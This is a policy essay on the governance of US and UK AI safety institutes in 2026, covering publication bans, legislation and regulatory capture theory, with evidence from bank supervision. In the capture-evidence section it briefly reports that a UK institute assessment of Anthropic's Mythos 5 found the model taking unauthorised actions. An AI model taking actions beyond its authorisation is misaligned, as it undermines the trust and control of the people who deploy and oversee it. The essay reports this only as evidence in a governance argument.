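On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the cyber risks of advanced AI. He told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's main civilian cyber-security agency to create a classified process for measuring what models can do. Developers could volunteer a model for up to 30 days of testing before wider release. The Commerce Department, which houses the centre, got only a consultative role, as the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out.

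A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. The centre went on testing models and working with other agencies in private, according to the article, which Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials thought the president had told a new group to do the centre's existing job and Cairncross wanted more say over testing. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together.

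The centre's tests seem to have had little effect on the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes who did have influence. Amazon had taken its safety concerns about Anthropic to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the letter to Anthropic. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed to restore access. Meanwhile, the centre's director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings in Washington.

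Another company's complaint seems to have influenced the decision more than the government's own tests did. The centre's results are secret and may have supported the complaint, in which case the outcome would have been the same. But the testers had little say in the decision, even though they worked in the department that made it. They had just as little say when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

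Members of Congress questioned the ban on publishing. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and praised the centre's public tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, for helping American businesses avoid unsafe products (Senator Budd's office, 2026). More questions followed in August, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, but in November the centre still wasn't publishing.

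This ban came from officials concerned with national security, not from a department that promotes industry. Budd wanted the research published partly because it would help American companies compete. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, wanted the centre strengthened. The pressure came from the White House, so the centre needed political insulation, and moving it out of the Commerce Department would not have kept its reports public.

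CNA reported an October plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where one of their superiors would be Cairncross, who had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing. In November, the Associated Press revealed a request to report informally to a White House office, which may be a looser version of the same plan. An informal arrangement makes it harder for Congress to establish who gave an instruction.

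Some people expect the move to bring greater prominence and hope it will bring more money. The greater prominence is plausible, because most of the people who settled the Anthropic dispute had the president's attention. Testers who work in the White House might at least be present when the next dispute is settled. The extra money is less certain because Congress decides the centre's appropriation, although a request with the president's support would have a better chance.

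Critics worry that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a security matter requiring secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He also objected that officials were not explaining decisions that greatly affect the public.

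Both sides could be right if the centre tells the president more and the public less. So far the losses are easier to see. In November, after five months' work, the centre had published no assessments from that period and had no permanent director, and its allocation was still $10m a year. The hopeful view would gain support if a decision on a model followed the centre's tests, or if the White House requested a bigger budget for the centre.

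### Why decision-makers trust like-minded advisers

*Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, offers an explanation of why decision-makers listen to some experts and not others. In its mathematical model, an expert knows something that a decision-maker doesn't. She can tell him anything without penalty, and he can't check it. Her bias is the gap between what she wants him to do and what he would want to do if he knew the facts.

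In their standard example, the unknown fact is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The number could represent how dangerous a new AI model is, with a minister choosing on the same scale how strictly to restrict it. He wants the restriction to match the danger, but his tester wants it to be 0.05 stricter. If he believed her, she would report a danger of 0.40 as 0.45. He can work this out and would discount what she reports, so she would exaggerate further, and her exact figures would soon be meaningless.

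Vaguer messages can still work. With a bias of 0.05, the tester can send three that the minister can usefully distinguish:

- "low", for dangers up to about 0.13, which leads him to choose a restriction of 0.07
- "medium", for dangers from there to about 0.47, which leads him to choose 0.30
- "high", for anything above that, which leads him to choose 0.73

He picks the middle of each range, which is 0.30 for "medium" and 0.73 for "high". At a danger of 0.47 she would like a restriction of about 0.52, which is equally far from both, so she has no reason to prefer either report. She prefers "medium" when the danger is lower than 0.47 and "high" when it is higher, so he can believe her.

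The maximum number of messages is the largest whole number N for which 2 × bias × N × (N − 1) is less than 1. With a bias of 0.05, three messages give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so the limit is three. With a bias of 0.25, two messages give exactly 1, so the limit is one and the minister learns nothing. The last column of the table shows how much the best possible advice reduces his average squared error.

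| Tester's bias | Distinguishable messages | Reduction in the minister's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

This supports part of the closeness argument, since a minister learns more from testers who want roughly what he wants. But the strict tester's "high" covers more than half the scale, because the minister suspects her of exaggerating, while her "low" is quite precise. If a tester is more lenient than the minister, her warnings are the more precise reports. A warning from testers inside a government that is enthusiastic about AI may therefore carry more weight than the same warning from a campaign group.

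In the model, however, trust comes from shared aims, and working near the decision-maker doesn't create them. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. A tester who thinks that AI needs many more guardrails will struggle to persuade him wherever she works, and moving her into the White House helps only if she and the president come to want similar things.

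Closeness to developers is dangerous for the same reason. Suppose that a tester once shared the minister's aims but has gradually come to agree with the developers and now wants restrictions 0.1 weaker than he does. He hasn't noticed, so when she reports a danger of 0.6 as 0.5, he believes her, and the public gets less protection than even the minister intended. By average squared error, her reports still serve him better than those of the tester with an open bias of 0.05, until her hidden bias passes about 0.13. But he can't tell when it does, and her errors always favour the companies.

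A tester's aims can also move towards those of a minister who is more lenient than the public. Suppose the gap between him and the public is 0.25. A tester who shares the public's aims can tell him nothing he will believe. If she adopts his aims, she can inform him fully, but everyone else learns nothing from her public statements. The public still gains something, because a lenient minister makes fewer mistakes when he knows the facts, but it loses an independent source by which to judge him.

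AI testers can often prove their claims, unlike the expert in Crawford and Sobel's model. They can show officials a log of an attack or have another team repeat it, and their loyalties then hardly matter. Trust matters more for judgements about the future that no experiment can settle, such as the directors' view in November that AI might outpace human control. An insulated body could therefore make up for some lost trust by showing its evidence, if the law allowed it to.

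### Writing the institutes into law

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the US centre's current work into law. Some members of Congress wanted far more money for the centre, but a procedural rule limited them to the $20m now in the bill. If the bill passed, the centre could do its present work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more", Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer. Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress unless both chambers pass it before this one ends on 3 January 2027.

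The Great American AI Act, the broader bill that would authorise $100m for the centre, was still a discussion draft in July. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote it, had included limits on state AI laws that most Democrats considered too broad, and they have since tried to pass parts of the bill separately. The draft would move the centre out of NIST but keep it within Commerce. The centre would license private organisations to audit developers' models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

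A statute might protect the centre from abolition, as Transformer expects, but it would have done much less about the events of 2026.

| What happened in 2026 | Would a basis in law have prevented it? | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The White House removed a director within days | Probably not | A fixed term, if the courts allowed it |
| Officials stopped the centre from publishing | Not without a specific duty to publish | A duty to publish, with a narrow exception for security |
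| The centre's tests had little influence on the Anthropic decision | No | A duty on the decision-maker to answer the centre's findings |
| Officials asked staff to report informally to the White House | Probably not | A duty to record instructions from outside the centre |

The remedies in the last column would somewhat reduce the president's control, and he could veto a bill containing them. The Brennan Center nevertheless argues that the task falls to Congress because it is the only branch that can establish and fund an independent testing authority.

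Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a smaller change to the classified process. Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. She proposes that research centres working for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations first. These centres don't depend on developers for money, and security agencies would still make the final decision. However, the Defense Department would choose the assessors, so they would be better insulated from AI companies than from the administration.

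British ministers have considered a change of status too. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that legislation would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which belongs to the government but runs its own affairs. Parliament had passed no such law by December 2026. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) goes further and suggests that the institute regulate the most powerful AI systems and enforce a ban on superintelligence. It cites the Labour manifesto's promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies" at the frontier.

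Making the institute a regulator would give its findings immediate force. It would probably also make developers more guarded, because engineers who now mention weaknesses to testers would be telling someone who could punish their company. The Commons business committee's plan for a separate regulator would reduce this problem, provided the institute didn't have to pass on everything it heard to the regulator.

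A duty to publish would be a more modest reform, and Britain already has a body that has such a duty and is close to ministers. The Office for Budget Responsibility forecasts the public finances, and its staff see the Treasury's plans before each budget and often talk to officials. But a 2011 law requires it to publish its forecasts and gives it complete discretion over how it prepares them. The chancellor also can't appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of a Commons committee. The comparison with the institute is imperfect because the law gives the office a right to government information, whereas the institute relies on AI developers to share their models voluntarily.

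A similar law could require the institute to publish its test results within, say, 90 days of a model's release. A minister could postpone a report on national security grounds but would have to tell a parliamentary committee. Some developers might share less under such a rule, but they would know the terms in advance. The duty should probably exclude private advice, such as the letter of 29 November, because the directors would write more cautiously or phone instead if they expected every letter to be published.

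## Capture and how to recognise it

Capture means that an industry repeatedly sways a public body's decisions in its own favour and against the public interest. A legal duty to publish would stop a minister from suppressing a safety body's report, but it wouldn't help if the testers had already softened the report to please a developer. Capture is easier to allege than to prove, because a captured body and an honest one will sometimes reach the same decision.

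### Why industries get their way

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and shape it to their own benefit. One of his examples was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers at least $5bn a year in higher prices. That was $25 for each of about 200 million Americans, too little to make most people study oil policy or change their vote. The oil companies had far more at stake and far fewer people to organise. They preferred a quota to a cash subsidy, which would have cost the public less, because new refiners would have entered the industry to claim a share of the subsidy.

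Politicians need votes and money, and an industry can help with both. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies, but voters hardly notice the small loss each refusal spares them.

Stigler looked for this pattern in American states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s. Railways feared trucks most on short journeys, and the limits tended to be stricter in states where the average rail journey was short. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Concern about road damage can't easily explain that difference.

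His other evidence was weaker. When he tried to predict which states would license barbers, dentists and other occupations first, more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. An article in ProMarket, published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming first among the paper's weaknesses. Readers now treat the paper as the founding text on regulatory capture, although Stigler never used that phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

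Frontier AI has the features that worried Stigler. A handful of companies build the models, and the people a bad model might harm are scattered and mostly unaware of the tests. He offered as a plausible conjecture that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into lobbying. But AI companies are also fierce rivals, so one company's influence can hurt another. Amazon's complaint about Anthropic in 2026, for example, seems to have helped persuade the US government to restrict Anthropic's models.

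The UK and US institutes can't grant most of the favours Stigler listed, which included subsidies, fixed prices and barriers to new competitors. But they can test a developer's model more narrowly, describe a flaw more mildly or delay a report until after the launch. A licensing law would make them more like the agencies he described, because a start-up might be unable to afford tests that OpenAI could easily pay for.

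### What counts as capture

Stigler inferred that a rule that benefited an industry was meant to do so. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) objects that this makes capture far too easy to find, because almost any public decision benefits somebody. It reserves the word for regulation that an industry directs "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards its own, and it requires "intent and action" by the industry. A single favourable decision therefore isn't enough, nor is a series of them that the industry did nothing to bring about.

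The UK and US institutes don't regulate anyone, but the definition applies readily to their decisions about what to test and how thoroughly, how to describe a flaw, and when to tell people about it. It also covers interests other than industry. A campaign group that wanted AI development to stop could capture a safety body by getting it to exaggerate dangers or keep quiet about safeguards that work.

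Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Suppose a safety body would prevent £100m of harm a year if nobody influenced it. If developers' influence cuts that to £70m, the capture is weak, because the public is still better off than with no testing. Capture is strong if the public would do better to scrap or completely replace the body. That could happen if the body's reassurances led hospitals and banks to rely on dangerous models they would otherwise have avoided.

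Defenders of closeness can accept some weak capture in exchange for early access, but they have to compare the result with what an insulated body would achieve. If a weakly captured body prevents £70m of harm and an insulated one with poorer access would prevent £80m, the captured body is £10m worse, even though it is much better than nothing. Showing that the UK institute does a lot of good therefore doesn't settle whether it would do more if it were insulated.

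Stigler mostly worried about industries that use regulation to shut out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think most recent complaints concern what they call corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or enforcement relaxed. Corrosive capture is the more likely danger for a safety body without legal powers. It would show up as shorter tests and gentler language, which the public might not notice.

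If a safety body reports no serious flaw in a model and someone later uses the model to help carry out a cyber-attack, capture is one of several possible explanations.

| Explanation | Why the report favoured the developer | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The developer acted to get a softer report | A request, favour or threat from the developer, followed by a change in the tests or the wording |
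| Honest agreement | The evidence at the time supported the developer | Independent testers who see the same evidence reach the same view |
| Incompetence | The testers missed the flaw | They miss similar flaws in every company's models |
| Political direction | A minister or the White House wanted a softer report | An instruction from government that no developer asked for |

Bad luck can be mistaken for any of these. The law professor James Kwak warns in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) that a bad outcome doesn't prove a bad decision. If testers correctly put a model's chance of serious misuse at 5%, about one in twenty such models will still be seriously misused.

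Incompetence is harder to tell from capture in AI testing than in many other fields. An incompetent tax inspector will overcharge some companies and undercharge others, but an incompetent AI tester mostly misses flaws, which always suits the developer. The most useful way to tell the two apart is to compare results across developers. If testers miss more flaws in the models of a developer that gives them generous access and job offers, and those models are no harder to test, incompetence alone doesn't explain the difference.

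Experts in industry and government can also make the same mistake. Clive Briault, a former British financial regulator, lists this possibility alongside capture in the title of his chapter in *Making Good Financial Regulation*, "Regulatory Capture, Political Dominance or Collective Intellectual Failure?" For example, developers and testers might share a mistaken belief about which experiments reveal a dangerous model. Hiring people with different training might correct that belief, but more insulation from ministers wouldn't.

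Political direction and capture can also occur together, since a company can lobby a minister who then instructs the testers. The White House's order that the US centre stop publishing looks like political direction, because no public evidence shows that a developer asked for it. If such evidence appeared, the order would begin to look like capture.

### How much honesty costs

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out how a government can stop an agency from hiding what it knows. In their mathematical model, Congress pays a company to provide a service, such as electricity, and an agency investigates the company's costs for Congress.

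The company knows whether its costs are naturally low or high, but Congress doesn't. A low-cost company can therefore pretend to be a high-cost one, make little effort to save money and keep the difference. The agency sometimes finds proof of the true costs. It can't forge proof, but it can hide it and claim to have found nothing, which the company would like it to do when the proof shows that costs are low.

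Suppose the company would lose £3m if the agency reported the proof. It will spend up to £3m to keep the agency quiet, but favours usually cost more to give than they are worth to the recipient. A bribe carries the risk of prosecution, and a £100 dinner may be worth less than £100 in cash to an official. If each £1 of benefit to the agency costs the company £1.50, the most it can offer is worth £2m to the agency. Congress therefore has to make an honest report worth at least £2m more to the agency than silence.

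Laffont and Tirole write this condition as (1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ the company's stake. Here s₁ is what the agency receives for reporting the proof, s₀ is what it receives for reporting nothing, and λ is the extra cost of giving a favour worth £1. In the example, the left side is 1.5 × £2m = £3m.

A government can also make favours harder to give, for instance by banning gifts or delaying moves to industry jobs. If £1 of benefit then costs the company £3, a reward of £1m is enough. Or it can reduce the company's stake by letting less depend on the agency's report. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress does this by weakening the high-cost company's incentive to save money, which makes it less profitable for a low-cost company to pretend its costs are high. But a company that really does have high costs will then make less effort to reduce them.

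When Congress sets the rewards correctly, nobody offers a bribe, but the possibility of bribery still leads Congress to pay the agency more and run the industry less efficiently than it would if officials were incorruptible. Laffont and Tirole compare visible corruption to the tip of an iceberg and the rules that prevent it to the larger part under water. The absence of bribery is therefore poor evidence that the rules against it are unnecessary.

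The low-cost company also makes smaller profits than it would if it couldn't offer favours, because Congress protects itself by reducing what the company can gain. Influence could hurt an AI developer in a similar way, because customers would give less weight to a clean result.

### What a developer can offer

Laffont and Tirole list favours subtler than cash that an industry can offer an agency, including future jobs, friendly personal relations and refraining from public criticism. An AI developer can also offer testers co-authorship of a research paper, praise in a system card or early access to its next model. Most of these are normal parts of scientific work. They become favours in Laffont and Tirole's sense only if the developer gives more of them to testers who keep quiet.

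Model access is an unusually cheap favour for a developer to offer. In the electricity example, the company spends £1.50 to give the agency £1 of benefit. A developer may spend very little to give testers a version of its model, and may learn something useful from their work, yet the testers can hardly do their jobs without it. If £1 of benefit costs only 50p to provide, a developer with £3m at stake could offer a favour worth up to £6m.

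| Illustrative case | Company's gain from silence | Cost of giving £1 of benefit | Reward needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary favours | £3m | £1.50 | £2m |
| Ordinary favours, tighter ethics rules | £3m | £3.00 | £1m |
| Ordinary favours, less depends on the report | £1.5m | £1.50 | £1m |
| Access to the next model | £3m | £0.50 | £6m |

The last figure is an upper limit, since no safety body will give up more for access than the access is worth to it. Even so, it shows another benefit of a legal right to test models, which is usually discussed as a way of getting access. Developers could no longer offer access as a favour, and it is the easiest favour for them to grant. They could still offer extra help, such as quick answers from their engineers, and a good law would cover some of that too.

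A safety body needs access to a developer's next model, while an individual tester may care more about a future job there or a joint paper with its researchers, so a rule that removes one temptation may leave the other in place. Economists' studies of officials who later joined private employers suggest that the prospect of a job can make officials stricter or more lenient, depending on how visible their decisions are.

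Each government pays its testers the same salary whether they find ten weaknesses or none, so their reward for honesty comes from professional pride, reputation and the hope of influencing policy. Publication supports all three. An official who stops a safety body from publishing therefore reduces its testers' reward for resisting developers, even if he has no wish to help those developers.

Paying testers a bonus for each flaw they find would be a mistake. Such bonuses work in Laffont and Tirole's model because the agency can't invent evidence. AI testers can prove that an attack worked, but they have to judge how serious it is, and a bonus would tempt them to rate every flaw as serious. It would be safer to reward work that a second team can check, including a careful test that found nothing.

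Pressure from a developer's opponents doesn't necessarily cancel out the developer's influence. Laffont and Tirole add to their model a group of environmentalists who want the regulated company to produce less. The environmentalists gain when the agency hides proof that costs are high, because a poorly informed Congress then orders less output. Congress has to reward the agency for resisting both the environmentalists and the company. Similarly, a safety body could end up hiding both flaws and successes if developers want the flaws hidden and campaigners want the successes hidden.

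The model's most doubtful assumption for AI is that the people at the top want the truth. Laffont and Tirole call their public-spirited Congress an oversimplification. A minister who has promised voters a developer's investment may be happy for his testers to find nothing, and he won't pay them extra for finding problems. One way to adapt the model is to treat the minister and the testers together as the agency, with Parliament above them. Parliament then needs its own way to learn what the testers found, which is a reason for political insulation even if no developer offers anyone a favour.

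### Influence without a bargain

Testers may favour a developer without being offered anything. Kwak calls this cultural capture and describes three ways it happens. Officials tend to trust people they see as members of their own group, adopt the views of high-status people, and listen to people in their social networks.

He takes his evidence from psychology and economics experiments. In one, Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another, people in a bargaining game offered more money to players labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were in effect random. These experiments show how easily loyalty and deference arise, but not how strongly either affects an expert who spends months on a technical report that colleagues will check.

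Kwak also describes a visit by America's new consumer finance regulator to a large bank in 2010. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied. But the person worked for another government regulator, which kept staff permanently at the bank. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would be in much the same position, working beside a developer's staff every day and seeing their own colleagues less often.

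All three of Kwak's routes to capture exist at the UK institute. Some of its senior people used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, the developers have enormous prestige among AI researchers, and the field is small enough for many testers to have friends at the companies. But a group identity can also make officials tougher. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, which tends to attract people who want to protect the environment. Researchers who take a large pay cut to test AI for dangers are probably more like the environmental officials.

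The more likely risk is that testers identify with AI safety researchers in general, including those on the developers' own safety teams. They might then share those teams' assumptions about which dangers matter and which safeguards are good enough, even though they would not want to spare a company embarrassment. Geoffrey Irving's complaint about groupthink in company safety teams suggests these assumptions can be narrow.

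Rules that make testers sell their shares or wait before taking a company job do little about this kind of influence, because it affects testers who have nothing to gain. A safety body could move testers between companies every year or so, and have some reports reviewed by people from outside the field, such as hospital safety inspectors or fraud investigators. Moving testers would make the work slightly less efficient, because each would need time to learn a new company's systems.

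Kwak accepts that cultural capture is usually impossible to prove, because people can nearly always give respectable reasons for what they believe. He also says that it isn't always capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, which requires that companies deliberately set out to shape officials' thinking and that the public suffer as a result. For example, a friendship between two former colleagues may distort a test without any company having planned it.

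### Splitting the work between bodies

If a single body would be easy to win over, a government could split oversight between two. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows mathematically that dividing tasks and sources of information among several regulators can protect against capture, even when none of them is public-spirited. This is because each regulator has less discretion, and so less power to do the company a favour.

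A simpler version of the idea uses the earlier numbers. Suppose that professional pride and reputation make an honest report worth £1.2m to a safety body. A developer with a £3m stake in keeping the evidence secret could spend up to that amount on ordinary favours, which would be worth £2m to the body, so it can win over a single body. If two bodies hold the same evidence, the developer has to give each at least £1.2m of benefit, which would cost it £3.6m. It doesn't try, because that is more than its stake.

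This works only if the two bodies are really separate. If they share a director, a minister or a group of friends, the developer may win over both with one favour. If they see different evidence, the developer needs to silence only the one that found the flaw.

A government could also have one body monitor companies before an accident and another investigate afterwards. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, consider companies whose activities may cause accidents, and find that separating the two jobs makes an investigation more likely and helps to prevent capture. This would suit AI well, because a body that tested a model before its launch and missed a flaw has a reason not to look too closely at the accident that followed. An outside investigator would also want the testing records, so the testers would know that somebody might later read them.

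Splitting oversight between two bodies has drawbacks. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, finds that two regulators can leave a company with less excess profit than one would, but can also make the outcome less efficient. In AI, the most serious practical problem would be staffing. There are too few good testers for one institute, and dividing them between two might leave both too weak to find the difficult flaws. Developers would also have to trust more people with their secrets and answer many questions twice.

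Having more than one regulator can make capture easier if companies can choose between them. Kwak describes an American banking regulator that seems to have attracted fee-paying banks by promising them lax supervision. A developer that shares models voluntarily can similarly choose between safety bodies by dropping the stricter one. The UK and US institutes already split oversight internationally in a rough way, since either could notice what the other had missed or played down. But the UK institute couldn't check anyone's conclusions on Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 while it didn't have the model. Split oversight therefore needs legal backing more than a single trusted tester does.

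### Putting the institutes to the test

Carpenter and Moss set out what an accusation of capture has to prove:

- what the public interest required, stated clearly enough for someone to show that it is wrong
- that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- that the industry intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused part of it

Very few accusations of capture meet Carpenter and Moss's definition. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls it "exceptionally demanding" and doubts that any case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss's best candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly in the United States and, according to Stigler, admitted no new major airline between 1938 and 1971. Even in this case, they think the evidence of the airlines' intent and action is incomplete.

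One reasonable view is that a safety body serves the public interest when its testers look first for the most serious harms, describe what they find accurately and report it in time for someone to act. Some people would add fairness to individuals or give it more weight. The main public evidence is judged by that standard below.

| Evidence | Did policy move away from the public interest? | Did developers gain? | Did developers cause it? |
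|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute drops bias, February 2025 | Disputed | Perhaps slightly | No public evidence |
| US institute gets a new name and mission, June 2025 | Disputed | In tone, but its work changed little | No public evidence |
| UK government's growth agreement with Anthropic, February 2025 | No change in testing shown | Anthropic did | Anthropic signed it, but nobody has linked it to a test |
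| OpenAI's campaign for a stronger US centre | Not on its face | Possibly | OpenAI acted openly |
| UK institute's critical findings, August and September 2026 | No | No | Not applicable |

How one judges the decision to drop bias depends on what one thinks the public interest is. Someone who worries mostly about biological weapons will see a small team concentrating on its most important work, while someone who worries about unfair decisions on loans or benefits will see it abandoning ordinary people. Developers also benefited only in part, because they escaped some awkward findings on discrimination, but a security institute that breaks their safeguards can embarrass them at least as much. Peter Kyle announced the change as his own, which fits political direction better than capture.

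The American centre kept doing nearly the same work after the 2025 change, although Howard Lutnick's promise to innovators makes that change sound more like a gift to industry. A president elected on a promise of lighter regulation could adopt business-friendly language without any company asking him to. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that developers asked for particular tests to stop and that the centre then stopped them.

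The agreement with Anthropic gave the British government a motive to go easy on the company, whose help it wanted with public services and growth. Carpenter and Moss compare this kind of evidence to a quarrel between a father and son days before the father is murdered. The police should take an interest in the son, but no court should convict him on the quarrel alone. No public evidence shows that the agreement changed a test. The clearest sign of influence would be a series of Anthropic models that got lighter testing than comparable models from companies with no such agreement.

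OpenAI's campaign is harder to interpret, because a company can want its tester strengthened for a good reason, such as reassuring customers with credible tests, or a bad one, such as hoping that a friendly federal body will head off tougher laws. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to fight the Interstate Commerce Commission. He argued that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision of the railways while its control was "almost entirely nominal", and he expected it to side with the railways more as it grew older. Carpenter and Moss point out that his letter, which scholars have often quoted as proof of capture, proves only what Olney expected.

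OpenAI's motives would be easier to judge from the specific measures it supports. More money for the centre costs the company nothing and might bring quicker tests. A legal duty to submit every model, or a right for the centre to publish without a developer's consent, would constrain OpenAI. A company that backed those powers would look much less like Olney's client, though it might still be following Stigler's logic if the duty were so expensive that small competitors couldn't meet it.

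The UK institute's behaviour in 2026 is the best evidence against capture on either side of the Atlantic. In August and September it published critical findings on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, even though it depended on both companies for access and British ministers were seeking AI investment. The August report on Anthropic's Mythos 5 described unauthorised actions that would worry customers, and a wholly captured body would have had strong reason not to publish it.

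Such findings are reassuring only to the extent that a captured body would have been less likely to publish them. Suppose an observer puts the chance of capture at 30%. She thinks an honest institute would have published a finding like this 80% of the time, and a captured one still 40% of the time, because it also needs to look credible. After one such finding she should lower her estimate to about 18%, and after two to about 10%. The second figure assumes that the two decisions to publish were independent, and they probably weren't, since the same directors and ministers were in charge.

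These findings are strong evidence against strong capture but much weaker evidence against weak capture. A tester who wanted to help a developer would be foolish to leave out a dramatic attack that several colleagues had seen. It would be easier to stop looking a week early or describe a pattern as a single incident, and readers couldn't detect either from the published reports.

The US centre is harder to judge because it has published no assessments since June, and its earlier public tests of DeepSeek's models are consistent with either capture or honest testing. Stigler would expect an American industry to want harsh reports on foreign competitors, but an honest tester would also publish such reports if the foreign models were unsafe. The centre could settle the question by running the same tests on American models and publishing both sets of results, though it would need the White House's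 permission.

The voluntary testing agreements might reveal more about capture than any report, but their detailed terms are not public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a developer may see a report before publication, how long it can delay one, or whether it can ask for cuts that go beyond trade secrets and dangerous instructions. Letting a developer correct factual errors would be harmless. If a developer had asked for a veto over conclusions and used it repeatedly, that alone would come close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture.

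Publishing the agreements with technical details removed would answer some of these questions. The institutes could also keep each draft a developer saw, along with the developer's comments, and let an auditor compare the drafts with the final reports. Britain's National Audit Office already has a legal right to see government departments' papers and could do this in confidence. It would need technical help to recognise when a small change of wording hid a large flaw.

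A government can guard against capture before it has proof of it. The evidence so far gives Britain little reason to dismiss anyone or end its arrangements with developers, but it does give both countries a reason to adopt precautions that would sacrifice little access or expertise, such as keeping drafts and publishing the terms on which developers share their models.

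## Evidence from banking, auditing, nuclear safety and aviation

AI testing is too new to show what happens when a government moves its testers closer to an industry or further away, but other industries have longer records. American bank supervisors have closed local offices, and state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining the same banks. An experiment in India changed who chose and paid pollution auditors, and Japan replaced a nuclear regulator that belonged to the ministry promoting nuclear power. Economists could measure what followed in banking and auditing because they had thousands of banks and hundreds of factories to compare. The evidence from nuclear power and aviation comes from inquiries into disasters, which each explain one failure in detail but can't show how often similar arrangements did no harm.

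### Banks whose supervisors moved away

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises US national banks from its Washington headquarters and more than 60 field offices. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2017), Gopalan, Kalda and Manela examined how banks behaved after their nearest OCC office closed. They compared these banks with others in the same metropolitan area between 1984 and 2014. They explain in *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that they took the offices' addresses from old internal telephone directories.

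The banks took more risk once their supervisors were further away. A bank's capital is its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. After a closure, the ratio of capital to assets fell by 3.7% compared with unaffected banks, so a bank that would have held $10 of capital for every $100 of assets held about $9.60. The banks had raised their dividends by 10% more than other banks did, and had not made unusual losses. More of them failed two to three years later. The 2017 draft's estimates imply one or two extra failures a year for every 1,000 affected banks.

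The evidence suggests that the OCC closed offices for reasons other than existing trouble at local banks. It usually closed a small office when a larger one nearby was losing work and could take over. State-chartered banks in the same places, which had different supervisors, did not change their behaviour after a closure. When an office opened, nearby national banks became more cautious. In the published version, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) add that banks lent more after losing their office.

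Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, found a similar pattern among small banks under all three federal banking regulators between 2002 and 2013. When a regulator's office closed, affected banks increased their lending by 6% to 10%, especially in riskier areas such as commercial property, and set aside too little money for bad loans. Those affected before the 2008–09 financial crisis were more likely to fail during it. Affected banks also earned lower returns relative to the risks they took, perhaps because they got less advice from their supervisors.

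Both studies measure a net effect, so some local examiners may have been too friendly with bankers and still have done more good than examiners who worked hours away. The reason for the effect is less certain than the effect itself. In the 2017 draft, a longer drive between bank and supervisor clearly made the effect stronger in only one size group. Banks that had dealt with the closed office the longest reacted less than others, which doesn't fit the idea that long acquaintance made the examiners effective.

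An office closure changed how easily an examiner could visit a bank, but not who employed, paid or could dismiss her. The bank studies therefore give good reason to let AI testers spend time inside the companies, but not to put them in a growth department or let them move freely between government and industry.

A supervisor can also lose staff when its office moves. Lim and colleagues describe a study by Kandrac and Schlusche of a regional supervisor of savings banks that moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Most of its examiners quit, and the savings banks they had supervised became riskier. The damage came from losing experienced people, so a government could do the same harm by moving a safety body to make it more independent. The UK institute's transfer to the Cabinet Office was less drastic because nobody had to move to another city.

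### Banks examined in turn by two supervisors

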